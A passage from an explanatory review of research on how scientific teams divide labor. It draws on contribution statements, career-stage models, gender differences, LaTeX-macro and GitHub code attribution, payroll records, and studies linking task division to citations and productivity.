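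The stricter version also kept the number of tasks per author and the number of authors per task. The real and random papers then contained each type of author about equally often. The shuffling can change who works alone on a task but not how many tasks have only one author, so this agreement is less informative than it looks.

The stricter comparison better shows which tasks people do alone. Specialists supplied materials or tools more often than expected and performed experiments much less often. Among the rarer tasks that authors described in their own words, some specialists supervised the research or revised the paper, while others collected samples, managed a database or gave technical support. Lu and colleagues infer that specialists include both team leaders and people with small, separate contributions. Versatiles more often obtained funding or designed software and models. In teams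 of more than five, there was at most about one specialist for every ten papers, so these patterns concern a small minority of authors.

### Differences between fields

Laboratory sciences divide their work more than mathematics or the social sciences do. In a 2016 study, Larivière and colleagues compared disciplines using 87,002 articles published in PLOS journals from 2008 to 2013. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, 27% to 29% of authors performed only one of the five tasks on the old PLOS form, and 10% or fewer performed all five. In mathematics, physics and professional fields, about 25% performed all five.

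Authors' tasks also differ by field. In psychology, the social sciences, mathematics, physics and professional fields, around 80% of a paper's authors helped write it. In biomedical research, clinical medicine and chemistry, the most common task was analyzing the data. In the laboratory sciences, authors who did only one task had most often performed experiments or supplied materials. In mathematics and physics, such authors were more likely to have worked on the writing than to have run an experiment.

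Team size may explain part of this, because Larivière and colleagues did not compare teams of the same size. Mathematicians tend to work in small groups, and small groups share more of their work in any field. High-energy physicists usually list authors alphabetically and include people so generously that one 2015 paper had more than 5,000 authors. Larivière and colleagues therefore suspect that the even contributions in physics reflect customs about credit more than equal work. Mathematics and physics also each make up less than 1% of the sample, while almost 88% of the papers are in biomedical research or clinical medicine.

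Haeussler and Sauermann controlled for team size when they compared new fields with established ones. They called a field new if its main professional society was founded after 1970, as in biotechnology, virology and computational biology. About 21% of papers listed at least one new field. In these papers, the share of the team who ran experiments was about 5 percentage points lower, and the share who wrote was 1.4 points higher. People who conceived the study were also somewhat less likely than in established fields to have written it up.

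If new fields have more new techniques to learn, the time needed to learn them, as with Babbage's apprentices, could explain the difference in experiments. Haeussler and Sauermann also connect the result to the burden of knowledge, since researchers in a new field that builds on older ones have more to learn. But the average member's overall share of activities was only 1.1 points lower in new fields, a small difference compared with the 37-point gap between pairs and teams of 14 or more.

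### Projects that span several fields

The two versions of Haeussler and Sauermann's study seem to conflict on interdisciplinary work. In the 2016 version, they found *less* division of labor in papers that listed more fields, though the differences were only a few percentage points. About 20% of papers had one field, 65% had two or three, and 16% had four or more.

The later version, *Division of labor in collaborative knowledge production*, appeared in *Research Policy* in 2020. The announcement from ESMT Berlin, Sauermann's business school, is headlined *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* and describes *greater* division of labor in interdisciplinary teams. The sample can hardly explain the change, since it contained 12,964 papers, only 31 fewer than before, and the shares of specialists and generalists in large teams were the same.

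The likely reason is a difference in what "interdisciplinary" means. In the announcement, Haeussler distinguishes teams of specialists from different fields, such as an engineer and a biologist, from teams whose members each have an interdisciplinary background, such as bioengineers. She says the two kinds divide their labor very differently, but counting the fields on a paper can't distinguish them. If an engineer and a biologist built a device and tested it in living cells, the engineer would probably build the device and leave the cells to the biologist. If two bioengineers did the same project, either could do some of both. Both papers could list engineering and biology, and so have the same count.

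If so, the 2016 result averages over two kinds of team and depends on how common each kind is among papers with many fields. That would also weaken Haeussler and Sauermann's earlier suggestion that specialists from different fields work together on the same activities, because some of the people sharing the experiments and analysis may have known more than one field. However, the 2016 version also reports that in projects with more fields, people who ran the experiments were less likely to analyze the data as well, even though larger shares of the team took part in each activity. This does point to field specialists who hand work to each other.

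## Which roles go to junior and senior scientists

A team's younger members tend to run its experiments. In *Task specialization across research careers*, Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020) compared contribution statements with the number of years since each author's first publication, using 70,694 medical and life science papers that PLOS journals published between 2006 and 2013. Authors most often performed experiments and analyzed data in their first five years, and did less of both as they became more senior. They wrote papers and supplied materials increasingly often until about 30 years after their first publication, then less often. They most often conceived studies between five and 30 years into their careers.

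*Persistent Hierarchy in Contemporary International Collaboration* (2024) finds a similar pattern in PLOS papers that use CRediT. Authors with more publications did less of the investigation, which covers experiments and data collection, and much more of the supervision. They also did much more reviewing and editing, but only slightly more drafting. Some of the writing credited to senior scientists on the older PLOS form may therefore have been commenting on someone else's draft.

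These comparisons are between today's students and today's professors, so they can't show whether a student who runs experiments now will later design studies or will leave before having the chance.

### Predicting roles over a whole career

A scientist with 40 publications may have a usable contribution statement for only one of them. To fill in the rest, Robinson-Garcia and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that represents variables as points joined by arrows. Each variable's probability depends directly only on its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any combination of values is then a product:

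f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × f(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The model predicted which of the five activities on the old PLOS form each author had done, using seven facts that publication databases contain for almost any paper. These were the author's position in the list, the numbers of authors, institutions and countries, the type of document, the years since the author's first publication, and the author's average number of papers per year. For example, the model might give a first author in her third year of publishing a high probability of having performed experiments, and a last author in her twenty-fifth year a low one.

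To test the model, Robinson-Garcia and colleagues divided the PLOS data into ten parts and repeatedly used nine of them to predict the tenth. The predictions were wrong 6% to 8% of the time. The team then used the model to predict the roles that 222,925 scientists, each with at least five papers, had on 6,236,239 publications.

To group the scientists, Robinson-Garcia and colleagues took the median of each scientist's predicted probabilities for each activity, for each career stage. They then looked for a few extreme profiles that could be mixed in different proportions to approximately reproduce everyone else's. A scientist whose mix was 60% of one profile, 30% of another and 10% of a third was assigned to the first. The table gives the three profiles for early-career scientists, who had first published at least five but less than 15 years earlier.

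| Type | Conceived | Wrote | Analyzed | Performed experiments | Supplied materials | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 70% | 67% | 57% | 0% | 43% | 2.4 activities |
| Specialized | 52% | 54% | 63% | 69% | 33% | 2.7 activities |
| Supporting | 28% | 27% | 41% | 22% | 33% | 1.5 activities |

The name "specialized" is misleading here. Based on the probabilities for this type, a specialized scientist does about 2.7 of the five activities on average, or 54%. This is more than leaders do and far above the 20% cut-off that Haeussler and Sauermann use for specialists. The main difference between the two types is that leaders no longer do experiments. A specialized scientist often resembles a doctoral student or postdoc who does most of the work on a project, including the experiments.

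Not every type exists at every stage, and scientists of different types seem to have very different prospects.

| Career stage | Years since first publication | Types found | Share who reached the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Under 5 | Specialized, supporting | 93% of specialized, 83% of supporting |
| Early | 5 to 14 | Leader, specialized, supporting | 84% of leaders, 30% of specialized, 16% of supporting |
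| Mid | 15 to 29 | Leader, specialized, supporting | 37% of leaders, 1% of specialized, 2% of supporting |
| Late | 30 or more | Leader, supporting | – |

Among the scientists who reached the late stage, 98% had been specialized as juniors, and 67% had been leaders in both the early and middle stages. Leaders became specialized or supporting scientists more often than the reverse. In the late stage, 66% of scientists were supporting, perhaps because they had left the leading role to younger colleagues. But late-career supporting scientists have a 57% probability of conceiving the study and a 48% probability of helping to write it, so they are closer to early-career leaders than to early-career supporting scientists.

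### What the predictions can't show

The model learned from 70,694 papers, so only about 1% of the 6.2 million publications could have observed roles. For the rest, the model infers probable tasks from author order, seniority and output. This assumes that a third author in, say, a small chemistry journal does the same work as a similar third author in PLOS ONE. The test used only PLOS papers, so it does not check this assumption.

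The low error rate is also hard to reconcile with the predicted probabilities for writing, which cluster around the middle of the range. A model that gives someone a 60% chance of having written a paper should be wrong about 40% of the time, not 6%. The test may have been easier than the real task, for instance if the model could use an author's other activities on the same paper as clues.

Some of the findings may also result partly from the method. Leaders published more than specialized scientists in the early and middle stages, but the number of papers per year was one of the model's inputs for estimating who did what.

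The survival figures have a similar problem. The publication data end in 2017, so nobody who first published after 2002 could have reached the middle stage, and nobody who started after 1987 could have reached the late one. Someone who first published in 2000 would have had only two or three years of mid-career papers. The model would assign her a higher probability of performing experiments than a colleague 25 years into their career, which makes her more likely to count as specialized. She also couldn't have reached the late stage, however successful she was. This could explain much of the gap between 37% and 1%. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only people who published in a PLOS journal between 2006 and 2013. Someone who started in 1985 and left in 1995 is missing.

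The observed change from technical to conceptual work with seniority is therefore much more secure than the survival rates of the three types.

### Women do more of the experiments

Robinson-Garcia and colleagues classified 43% of men and 27% of women as leaders at the early career stage, 77% and 65% at the middle stage, and 35% and 31% at the late stage. At the early stage, they classified women as specialized more often than men.

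The model did not use gender as an input, so the gap between men and women in predicted roles can only come from differences in the inputs it did use, such as author position, years of publishing and papers per year. It would predict the same roles for a man and a woman with the same record, even if they did different work.

*Is science built on the shoulders of women?* (Macaluso, Larivière and colleagues, 2016) examined the roles that authors reported in more than 85,000 PLOS articles from 2008 to 2013. Women were more likely than men to have performed the experiments, while men were more likely to have done each of the other four activities. The gap in experimental work was the same size at every academic age, so it can't be explained by women in science being younger on average and younger scientists doing more experiments. The share of women doing experiments fell with seniority but stayed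 above that of men with the same experience.

The finer CRediT categories give partly different results. *Persistent Hierarchy* compares men and women with similar numbers of publications. As expected, the men did less investigation and more supervision, but they also wrote fewer first drafts and did less methodology and formal analysis. Men's apparent lead in writing on the old form may therefore come from something other than drafting. The sample consists of international collaborations, so the results may differ in an ordinary laboratory.

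*Gender Disparities in Contributions, Leadership, and Collaboration* (2024) finds that women in software systems research did about as much investigation, methodology and formal analysis as men, and more of the conceptualization and writing, so women don't do more of the experimental work in every field. Their participation dropped sharply in supervision and validation. Supervision is the only role in which men did more in both studies that used CRediT. That could reflect who holds senior posts, since publication counts are only a rough measure of seniority.

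### Careers without a lead role

Many scientists now publish for a few years without ever leading a paper. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, followed researchers in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. The share who spent their whole publishing career as supporting authors, meaning they never led a paper, rose from 25% in the 1960s to 60%, while the time it took for half of a cohort to stop publishing fell from 35 years to five. This definition differs from that of the supporting type above, which is based on predicted tasks.

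The study covered about 110,000 scientists, according to Georgia Tech's 2018 announcement, *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of "Supporting Scientists" on Research Teams*. The researchers could not determine where people went after they stopped publishing. Some may have moved into teaching, research administration or industry, so they did not necessarily leave science.

Larger teams don't explain the rise, because they don't reduce the number of lead positions per researcher. Suppose 100 researchers publish 100 papers a year. With two authors per paper, each researcher appears on an average of two papers, and with four authors, on four. There are 100 first-author positions in both cases. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) studied more than 200,000 early-career researchers in science, engineering and health. Recent cohorts appeared on more papers than earlier ones, but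 their output was flat or lower once Leibel divided the credit among coauthors. A young scientist's longer publication list therefore doesn't mean that she has had more chances to lead.

The share of scientists who never lead could rise because shorter careers leave less time to do so, or because teams have added people who were never meant to lead. Teams may also now list technicians as authors when they would once have thanked them in a footnote. In that case, some of the growth would come from wider recognition rather than from more people doing this work.

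In *Gender and Attrition in the Changing Organization of Scientific Work*, Woo and Lee applied a similar definition to 658,049 authors in the United States who began publishing between 1951 and 2012. They counted anyone who was ever a first author as a lead author. Men and women now have nearly the same chance of becoming a lead author.

| Field | Began publishing | Women who ever led | Men who ever led | Gap |
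|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1950s | 52.6% | 88.3% | 35.7 points |
| Chemistry | 2010–2012 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 2.4 points |
| Biology | 1950s | 67.4% | 87.1% | 19.7 points |
| Biology | 2010–2012 | 62.3% | 63.7% | 1.4 points |

The gap closed mostly because men's share fell, and in biology women also became slightly less likely to lead. Equal chances of first authorship don't mean that men and women do the same work. Woo and Lee matched some of the authors in their data to contribution statements and found that 69% of female lead authors in biology had performed experiments, about the same as male supporting authors (68%).

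Supporting authors have much shorter careers than lead authors. In biology, half had stopped publishing after four years, compared with nine years for lead authors. Across biology and chemistry, supporting authors left at an 84% higher rate than lead authors, after Woo and Lee controlled for gender and for unusually high early output, citations and team size. In psychology and sociology, the rate was 129% higher.

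Part of this difference could be an artifact, because people who stay longer have more chances to lead. Woo and Lee found that 90% of eventual lead authors published their first lead paper within five years in biology and within four in chemistry. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because half of the supporting biologists had already left by year four, and some of them might have led a paper in year five.

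Working in a field with large teams may hurt a young scientist's prospects whatever her own role. Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, followed people who earned American doctorates between 1969 and 2004. Graduates were 25% less likely to get a tenure-track job and 28% less likely to get tenure for each additional author on the average paper in their field when they graduated. Andalón and colleagues suggest that hiring committees find it harder to judge one person's ability from a paper with many authors, and so favor people who are already established. The researchers deliberately used the field average because someone on a larger team may publish more and do better than her competitors, but the number of permanent jobs doesn't increase when everyone's team grows.

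### Does technical work prepare people to lead?

Running experiments is a normal part of becoming a lead scientist. In Woo and Lee's matched sample, 61% of lead authors in biology had performed experiments, compared with 73% of supporting authors. The difference was much larger for conceiving studies, which more than half of the lead authors had done, compared with only 17% of the supporting authors. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' finding that 98% of late-career scientists had been specialized as juniors also supports this view of experimental work, though less strongly than it may seem, because about 85% of all juniors were specialized.

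It is harder to tell whether people leave because they do only technical work. A student who plans to become a doctor might be happy to run experiments for two years and then leave. A professor might give the interesting questions to the students who already seem most promising. In either case, supporting roles would be correlated with short careers even if the roles had no effect. But someone who never chooses a research question gets no practice at it and has little to show a hiring committee that wants an independent researcher.

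Controlling for early publications doesn't separate these explanations very well, because it leaves out ambition and career plans. It may also hide part of the effect, since a person's early output depends on the role she was given. Woo and Lee acknowledge that unmeasured factors could affect both career type and departure, and Robinson-Garcia and colleagues say that their associations would need a causal analysis.

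The most direct evidence comes from surveys of how supervisors divide work with their students. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021), in *Early career training and development of academic independence*, asked 188 life scientists at Japanese universities how much responsibility they had for different parts of their doctoral research. Most reported major responsibility for planning and performing experiments. Responsibility for conceptual work varied more, with 46% reporting major responsibility for choosing the subject, 68% for forming hypotheses and 71% for writing.

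Respondents with major responsibility for these conceptual tasks were 37% more likely to have become associate professors than those with none, and 8% more likely to have become full professors. Responsibility for experiments made no significant difference. Experimental training may still matter, because if nearly everyone had it, the survey could hardly detect the effect of lacking it. The sample also contains only people who stayed in academia and went on to supervise students, so it can't show whether conceptual work helps people stay. Some respondents were recalling doctorates from more than 20 years earlier, and successful scientists may remember themselves as more independent than they were.

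Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama tried to account for selection by controlling for what each person had published before starting the doctorate, and the result hardly changed. They also found that supervisors who had major responsibility for choosing their own doctoral subject were 27% more likely than those who had none to give their students the same responsibility. Part of the difference between students therefore seems to depend on the supervisor's habits rather than the student's promise, which makes it somewhat less likely that selection explains everything.

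Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 Japanese supervisors and their 791 doctoral students. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term and better in the long term. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that conceptual responsibility itself affects performance, because if professors had simply given autonomy to their ablest students, those students should have done better from the start. Professors might still have picked students who were slow but original.

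Shibayama's result also suggests why so many juniors do mainly technical work. A student's slow start delays the supervisor's results, while most of the benefit of training comes after the student has left. A professor who needs results before a grant runs out therefore has a reason to choose the question herself and give the student the experiments.

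## How far contribution statements can be trusted

Most of the evidence that students run experiments while professors design studies comes from forms that authors fill out about themselves and each other. Solen and colleagues point out that nothing prevents authors from omitting or inventing contributions, and Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2024) write in *Beyond Authorship* that journal editors struggle to check what authors declare. Researchers can still test the forms by asking the same people twice or by comparing them with other records of the work, such as text files, code histories and payrolls.

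### Asking twice

The Croatian Medical Journal collected contribution statements twice for 201 manuscripts it received in 2001 and 2002. The corresponding author first filled out a checklist of 11 contributions for the whole team. Four to six weeks later, every author, including the corresponding author, filled out a blank copy about their own work. About 70% of corresponding authors changed at least one answer about themselves, though even a 10% chance of changing each of the 11 answers would produce that figure. Only 4% changed their answer about conceiving and designing the study, but 20% did so for drafting the article and 23% for supplying materials or patients. The other authors also claimed more contributions than the corresponding author had credited to them. PLOS statements probably share this problem, since the corresponding author assigns everyone's roles.

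Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of papers. The form's design is a bigger worry because it can push everyone's answers in the same direction. Ivaniš, Hren and colleagues (2008), in *Quantification of Authors' Contributions and Eligibility for Authorship*, compared different forms among 865 authors on 181 manuscripts at the same journal. In a one-page report under the same title, 65% of authors who answered yes or no did not meet the standard medical criteria for authorship, compared with 14% of those who rated how much they had contributed. Those who gave ratings also reported more kinds of contribution. Someone who had commented briefly on a draft may have hesitated to answer "yes" but been willing to circle a low number. The one-page report concludes that ratings may be more accurate, but a scale could tempt people to claim a little of everything.

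A yes-or-no form hides effort and also leaves each author to decide how much work deserves a "yes". The form's wording affects that decision. *Author contributions to ecological publications* cites another comparison at the Croatian journal, in which 63% of authors failed the criteria on a form with general categories, but only 19% failed on a checklist that made clear which contributions counted.

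Authors also have reasons to distort their answers, because a contribution statement is partly a claim to credit. An assistant professor told Solen and colleagues that statements could expose advisors who take credit for their students' work. But students may find it hard to contradict an advisor whose support they need, so the published statement may record what the team could agree on. Other authors treat the declaration as paperwork. *Why do you think you should be the author on this manuscript?* reports that when the Croatian journal asked people why they should be authors, a few just wrote "Yes".

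Some authors, however, do not adjust their answers to satisfy the journal, even when they could easily have ticked "reviewing and editing" as well. Maddi and Teixeira da Silva examined 81,823 PLOS ONE papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 9% listed at least one author whose declared roles, such as only obtaining funding, did not justify authorship under their reading of the rules.

### Who typed the paper

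Many mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which the text contains commands. Authors often define their own shortcuts, called macros, and tend to reuse them from paper to paper. To print ℝ, the symbol for the real numbers, one author might define `\Reals` and another `\R`. Readers see the same symbol, but the source file preserves the macro.

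Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, used these habits to work out who wrote what. They listed the macros in each author's earlier papers and looked for them in the source files of later ones. If a macro appeared in several coauthors' histories, those coauthors shared the credit. They calculated each author's share of the writing as the number of different macros matched to that author, divided by the total for all authors.

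In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, 40 macros matched Lindner's history and 8 matched Huber's, so the method attributes 5/6 of the writing to Lindner and 1/6 to Huber. These shares depend on habits as well as effort, because someone who uses many shortcuts will appear to have written more than someone who types everything out. Lindner had used 195 different macros in 48 papers and Huber only 26 in 42, so far more macros could identify Lindner's writing.

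Yang, Pei and Wu collected 1.6 million source files from the preprint server arXiv and identified at least one contributor in 730,914 papers with more than one author. They checked the results against almost 1,300 contribution statements from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. The precision was 0.88, meaning 88% of the people the method identified as writers were also writers according to the statements. The recall was 0.69, so the method missed 31% of the writers in the statements.

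The precision is less impressive than it sounds. Around 80% of authors on PLOS papers in mathematics and physics report helping with the writing, so picking authors at random from them would already give a precision of about 0.80. The comparison also can't show which record is wrong when the two disagree.

A better check comes from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor that logs every change. Yang, Pei and Wu had logs for only two papers, which gave them 14 records, each covering one author's work on one paper. Their hand counts of the edits had a correlation of 0.50 with the macro estimates (p = 0.07). With so few records, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. An earlier version of the study, Pei, Yang and Wu's *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025), reports a rank correlation of 0.6 with p below 0.05, also from 14 records on two papers. Because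 the result meets the usual threshold for significance with one statistic but not the other, it is weak evidence either way.

Evidence on who contributed to which sections of a paper fits the contribution statements. In 411,808 papers, first authors' macros were more concentrated in technical sections, such as the methods and results, while last authors' macros were more concentrated in the conceptual sections (the introduction, discussion and conclusion). In a smaller set of 61,931 papers, people who contributed to one conceptual section tended to contribute to the others, and the same was true of technical sections.

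The measure is the fraction of an author's own macros that appear in each section, so last authors can score higher than first authors on the introduction without having written most of it. Suppose a first author has 30 macros in a paper, 9 of them in the introduction, and the last author has 6, with 3 in the introduction. The last author is more focused on the introduction (50% compared with 30%), but the first author contributed three times as many macros to it. First authors contributed the most overall, so the results are compatible with a student drafting the whole paper and a professor revising mainly the introduction and discussion.

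The method probably undercounts junior authors. A student writing a first paper has no earlier macros to match, and so gets no credit. The professor's history includes the macros from every paper the professor coauthored, even if former students typed them. If the new student starts from one of the group's old files, the method will attribute the student's typing to the professor. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate junior scholars and overestimate senior ones.

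This bias matters because junior authors seem to do much of the typing. Rotabi, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kleinberg (2017), in *Competition and Selection Among Conventions*, looked at pairs of authors who had used different names for the same macro and then wrote their first paper together. The joint paper usually used the less experienced author's macro name, and did so more often when the gap in experience was larger. Its title usually followed the more experienced author's style. Rotabi and colleagues suggest that younger authors have more control over the details of putting a paper together, while older ones have more say over what readers will notice.

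### Who wrote the code

Code histories are more direct than macros because they record which account made each change. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) collected papers whose code is public on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They kept 138,596 papers that each had a single repository (a project's code and its history) that no other paper used.

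The harder part was matching accounts to authors, since Jane Doe might program as "jdoe" or under a name unrelated to her own. Two people labeled 2,999 author-account pairs as matching or not, and Brown and colleagues trained a language model on most of them. On the held-out pairs, 94% of the model's matches were correct, and it found 95% of the true matches. On 60 papers from other sources, the figures were 92% and 87%.

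For the main analysis, Brown and colleagues kept 19,900 papers with three to 11 authors, at least one citation and no code changes more than 90 days after publication. About 88% came from Papers with Code, a site that links machine-learning papers to their code, so the results are closer to the daily work of AI alignment than PLOS statements from biology and medicine are.

The average paper had 4.8 authors, only one of whom contributed code. About 70% of first authors did so, compared with 10% of middle authors and 8% of last authors. Larger teams did not have noticeably more coding authors.

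In 28.6% of the papers, at least one person who contributed code did not match any author. Brown and colleagues looked up 200 of these unmatched people and found that only 39% were not authors, while 30.5% were authors whom the model had missed and 30.5% were unclear. If every affected paper had one unmatched coder, about 11% of all papers would have a coder who was not an author, or 20% if all the unclear cases were non-authors. Both shares could be somewhat higher, because the affected papers had 1.6 unmatched coders on average. But about half of the unclear accounts owned the repository, so many of them probably belonged to the main programmer, who may well have been an author.

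Half of the confirmed non-authors had made less than 3% of the saved changes, but a quarter had made more than about 11%, and a few had made nearly all of them. Saved changes are only a rough measure of effort, and the histories miss people whose code a colleague uploaded. Brown and colleagues think this especially affects junior researchers and staff without access to the repository.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether coding was associated with recognition. Each additional coding author was associated with about 4% more citations, but this association disappeared after they accounted for the paper's field or whether it was free to read. For individuals, they measured recognition with the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Among 53,681 researchers, those who had coded for all their papers in the dataset had an h-index 62%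 lower than non-coders with the same number of publications.

The lower h-index of constant coders is poor evidence that coding harms careers. Coders are mostly first authors, who are often students, and the h-index rises with time as citations accumulate. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap between constant coders and non-coders was only about 22%, and occasional coders had a slightly higher h-index than non-coders. None of the models includes years since a researcher's first paper, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

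The code histories support the contribution statements about which authors do technical work, but suggest that teams share it less widely. About 22% of authors in the code study had contributed code, while almost three times that share took part in data analysis in Haeussler and Sauermann's PLOS ONE sample. The fields differ, and people can analyze data without writing code, but a gap this large strengthens the suspicion that the old PLOS form exaggerated how widely teams share analysis.

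### People missing from the author list

A contribution statement omits the work of anyone who isn't an author. In *Women are credited less in science than men*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) used university payroll records, which show who received wages from each research grant, to identify 128,859 people who worked in 9,778 teams between 2013 and 2016. Only 17% of them were an author or inventor on any paper or patent from 2014 to 2016. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how much the authors differed from the workforce.

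| Job | Share of workforce | Share who were ever authors or inventors | Share of all authors and inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 15% | 46% | 40% |
| Postdocs | 9% | 25% | 13% |
| Graduate students | 24% | 19% | 27% |
| Research staff | 35% | 9% | 18% |
| Undergraduates | 17% | 3% | 3% |

Many of the missing people had not been denied credit they deserved. Someone hired in 2016 would hardly have had time to publish, and being paid from a grant doesn't prove that someone contributed to a particular paper. But in a separate survey of 2,660 scientists, 43% of women and 38% of men reported that others had excluded them from authorship. People may overrate their own work, so these figures are probably an upper estimate of how many were wrongly excluded.

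Leaving contributors out of the statements distorts measures of division of labor. A paper might list six authors, of whom three (50%) ran experiments and four (67%) helped with the writing. If two unlisted technicians also ran experiments, the real shares are five out of eight (63%) for experiments and four out of eight (50%) for writing. The statement makes writing look more widely shared than experiments, when the reverse is true.

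Contribution statements may also distort comparisons between men and women. In the payroll data, women were 13% less likely than men to be authors on a given paper from their team, after Ross and colleagues accounted for job title, days worked and team. If the women left out were mostly running experiments, women's share of experimental work is even larger than the statements show.

Contribution statements also miss the judgment that laboratory work requires. In *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) argue that preparing samples and operating instruments can fail in many ways, often unexpectedly, and that someone must decide how to deal with these failures. They draw on earlier studies, including Barley and Bechky's 1994 fieldwork on laboratory technicians. If a stained sample looks blank under the microscope, for example, the chemical may be too old, the technician may have cut the sample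 badly, or the protein may really be absent. Deciding which to check first takes judgment about what the result means, but a contribution form would record it only as performing experiments. A technician who solves such problems every week may be following someone else's plan, but that plan did not specify most of the work.

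## Whether divided labor produces more or better research

Researchers have tried to find out whether dividing labor improves research by comparing how teams split their work with what they produced, since even a perfect record of who did what would not show whether the split helped. But "better" can mean several things. A team may publish many papers that few people cite, or a single paper that combines ideas nobody had put together before. It may also publish more in total while each member produces less.

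Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, imagines a program officer with $1.5 million left to fund either one team of 15 scientists or three teams of five. If the large team published six papers and each small team published three, the large team would be twice as productive as any one small team, but the three small teams would publish nine papers for the same money. In the studies Cummings reviewed, larger science teams published more papers and received more citations, but held fewer meetings and did less to pass on knowledge. Most of these results are totals for a whole team, so they don't show whether one large team or several small ones would produce more for the same money.

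Some of the evidence concerns the size of teams rather than how they divide their work. Adams and colleagues (2005) found that scientific output and influence rise with team size and, because larger teams divide their labor more, inferred that dividing labor makes science more productive. But larger teams may also have more money, more equipment and more ambitious projects, any of which could explain their success.

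### Citations before and after accounting for team size

Haeussler and Sauermann used contribution statements to separate team size from division of labor. They counted the citations that 12,990 of their PLOS ONE papers had received by October 2014, and related them to the share of activities that the average team member performed. They controlled for the paper's field, length, funding and publication date, the number of institutions, and the authors' earlier publications and citations.

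At first they ignored team size, and papers with more divided labor had more citations. When they compared only teams with the same number of authors, papers with more divided labor had fewer. The coefficient on the average share of activities went from −0.234 to +0.155. (A higher share means less division, so a positive coefficient favors teams that share their work.)

A small made-up example shows how this can happen.

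| | Papers with shared labor | Average citations | Papers with divided labor | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teams | 80 | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Large teams | 20 | 30 | 80 | 28 |
| All teams | 100 | 20.4 | 100 | 25.6 |

Among both small and large teams, papers with divided labor average two fewer citations than papers without it. They average about five more across all teams only because 80% of them come from large teams, which receive more citations however they organize their work.

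In the real data, the relationship between a paper's citations and its number of institutions reverses in the same way. Each additional institution was associated with about 3% more citations before Haeussler and Sauermann accounted for team size and about 1% fewer afterward.

The real differences are much smaller than those in the example. Among teams of equal size, an increase of 17 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the average share of activities was associated with about 2.7% more citations, which is less than one extra citation for the average paper, which had 24.

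Whether to hold team size constant is also debatable. A project that needs 20 people may be impossible unless they divide the work. In that case, part of the benefit of dividing labor is that it makes a large team possible, and comparing teams of the same size leaves that benefit out of the estimate. The reversal therefore doesn't show that science would gain from less division of labor. It does undermine Adams and colleagues' inference, because the advantage of large teams need not come from how they divide their work.

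Teams with a larger share of generalists also tended to receive more citations. The estimates imply about 2% more citations if one member in five had been a generalist instead of someone with a medium range of activities. The share of specialists made no detectable difference.

Papers had more citations when larger shares of the team ran the experiments and wrote the text, but not when more people conceived the study, analyzed the data or supplied materials. Having everyone write is probably not the best approach, though. Haeussler and Sauermann divided each team into members whose earlier papers had been cited more or less than the team's median. Papers had more citations when more of the highly cited members wrote, but slightly fewer when more of the others did.

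Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that accomplished scientists may notice unexpected results when they run experiments and explain the important findings better when they write, but that they may also put more of their time into projects that already look promising. They say that they did not correct for teams choosing their own size and division of labor, and that some teams care more about speed, cost or training students than about citations.

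### Whether professors should still run experiments

The best arrangement may depend on how predictable the research is. In *Organizational design of University laboratories*, Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2015) surveyed Japanese biology professors and concluded that overlapping roles are more productive in basic research and strictly separate roles in applied research. An earlier version, *Adaptating Organization in Science* (2013), describes the survey more fully.

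In 2010 Shibayama and colleagues wrote to 900 professors who ran laboratories, and 396 replied. Most of the analysis covers the 309 laboratories with at least one doctoral student and one junior researcher (a postdoc, lecturer or assistant professor). The professors rated how much people of each rank took part in six tasks, from choosing a subject to writing the paper, with 0 for no role, 1 for a supporting role and 2 for a leading role. Just over half described their research as mostly basic, the most extreme answer on a five-point scale, and Shibayama's team classified the rest as applied.

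Only 35% of the laboratories fit the usual picture, in which the professor plans and everyone else carries out the plan. Students or junior researchers had a leading role in planning in about a third of the laboratories, and the professor had a leading role in experiments or data analysis in about half.

Shibayama and colleagues measured productivity by citations and papers per staff member over five years. A one-point increase in the professor's involvement in experiments and analysis was associated with about 59% more citations per staff member in basic laboratories and about 32% fewer in applied laboratories.

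One professor said in an interview that professors who only manage often misinterpret results and give "silly instructions", because experimental techniques depend so much on tacit knowledge. The professor added that team members follow these instructions, especially when they come from someone famous. These mistakes would do the most damage in basic research, where each result may change the plan. In applied research, the plan is less likely to change, so a professor's time may be better spent away from the bench. If the same holds in AI alignment, a research lead on an exploratory project should keep running some of the experiments, while someone in charge of a fixed set of tests could leave them to others.

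A one-point increase in junior members' involvement in planning was associated with about 52% more citations per staff member in basic laboratories and 43% more in applied ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even applied laboratories seemed to gain citations from letting juniors help plan, although their number of papers did not rise. The argument for strict separation in applied research therefore applies mainly to keeping professors out of bench work.

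In basic laboratories, productivity was also higher when junior researchers had a leading role in planning, but it seemed to be lower when doctoral students had one too. In applied laboratories, productivity was highest when both groups had a leading role, perhaps because planning applied research takes less time to learn. The results on writing are harder to interpret because the 2013 version attributes the benefit to members' writing in one passage and to the professor's writing in others.

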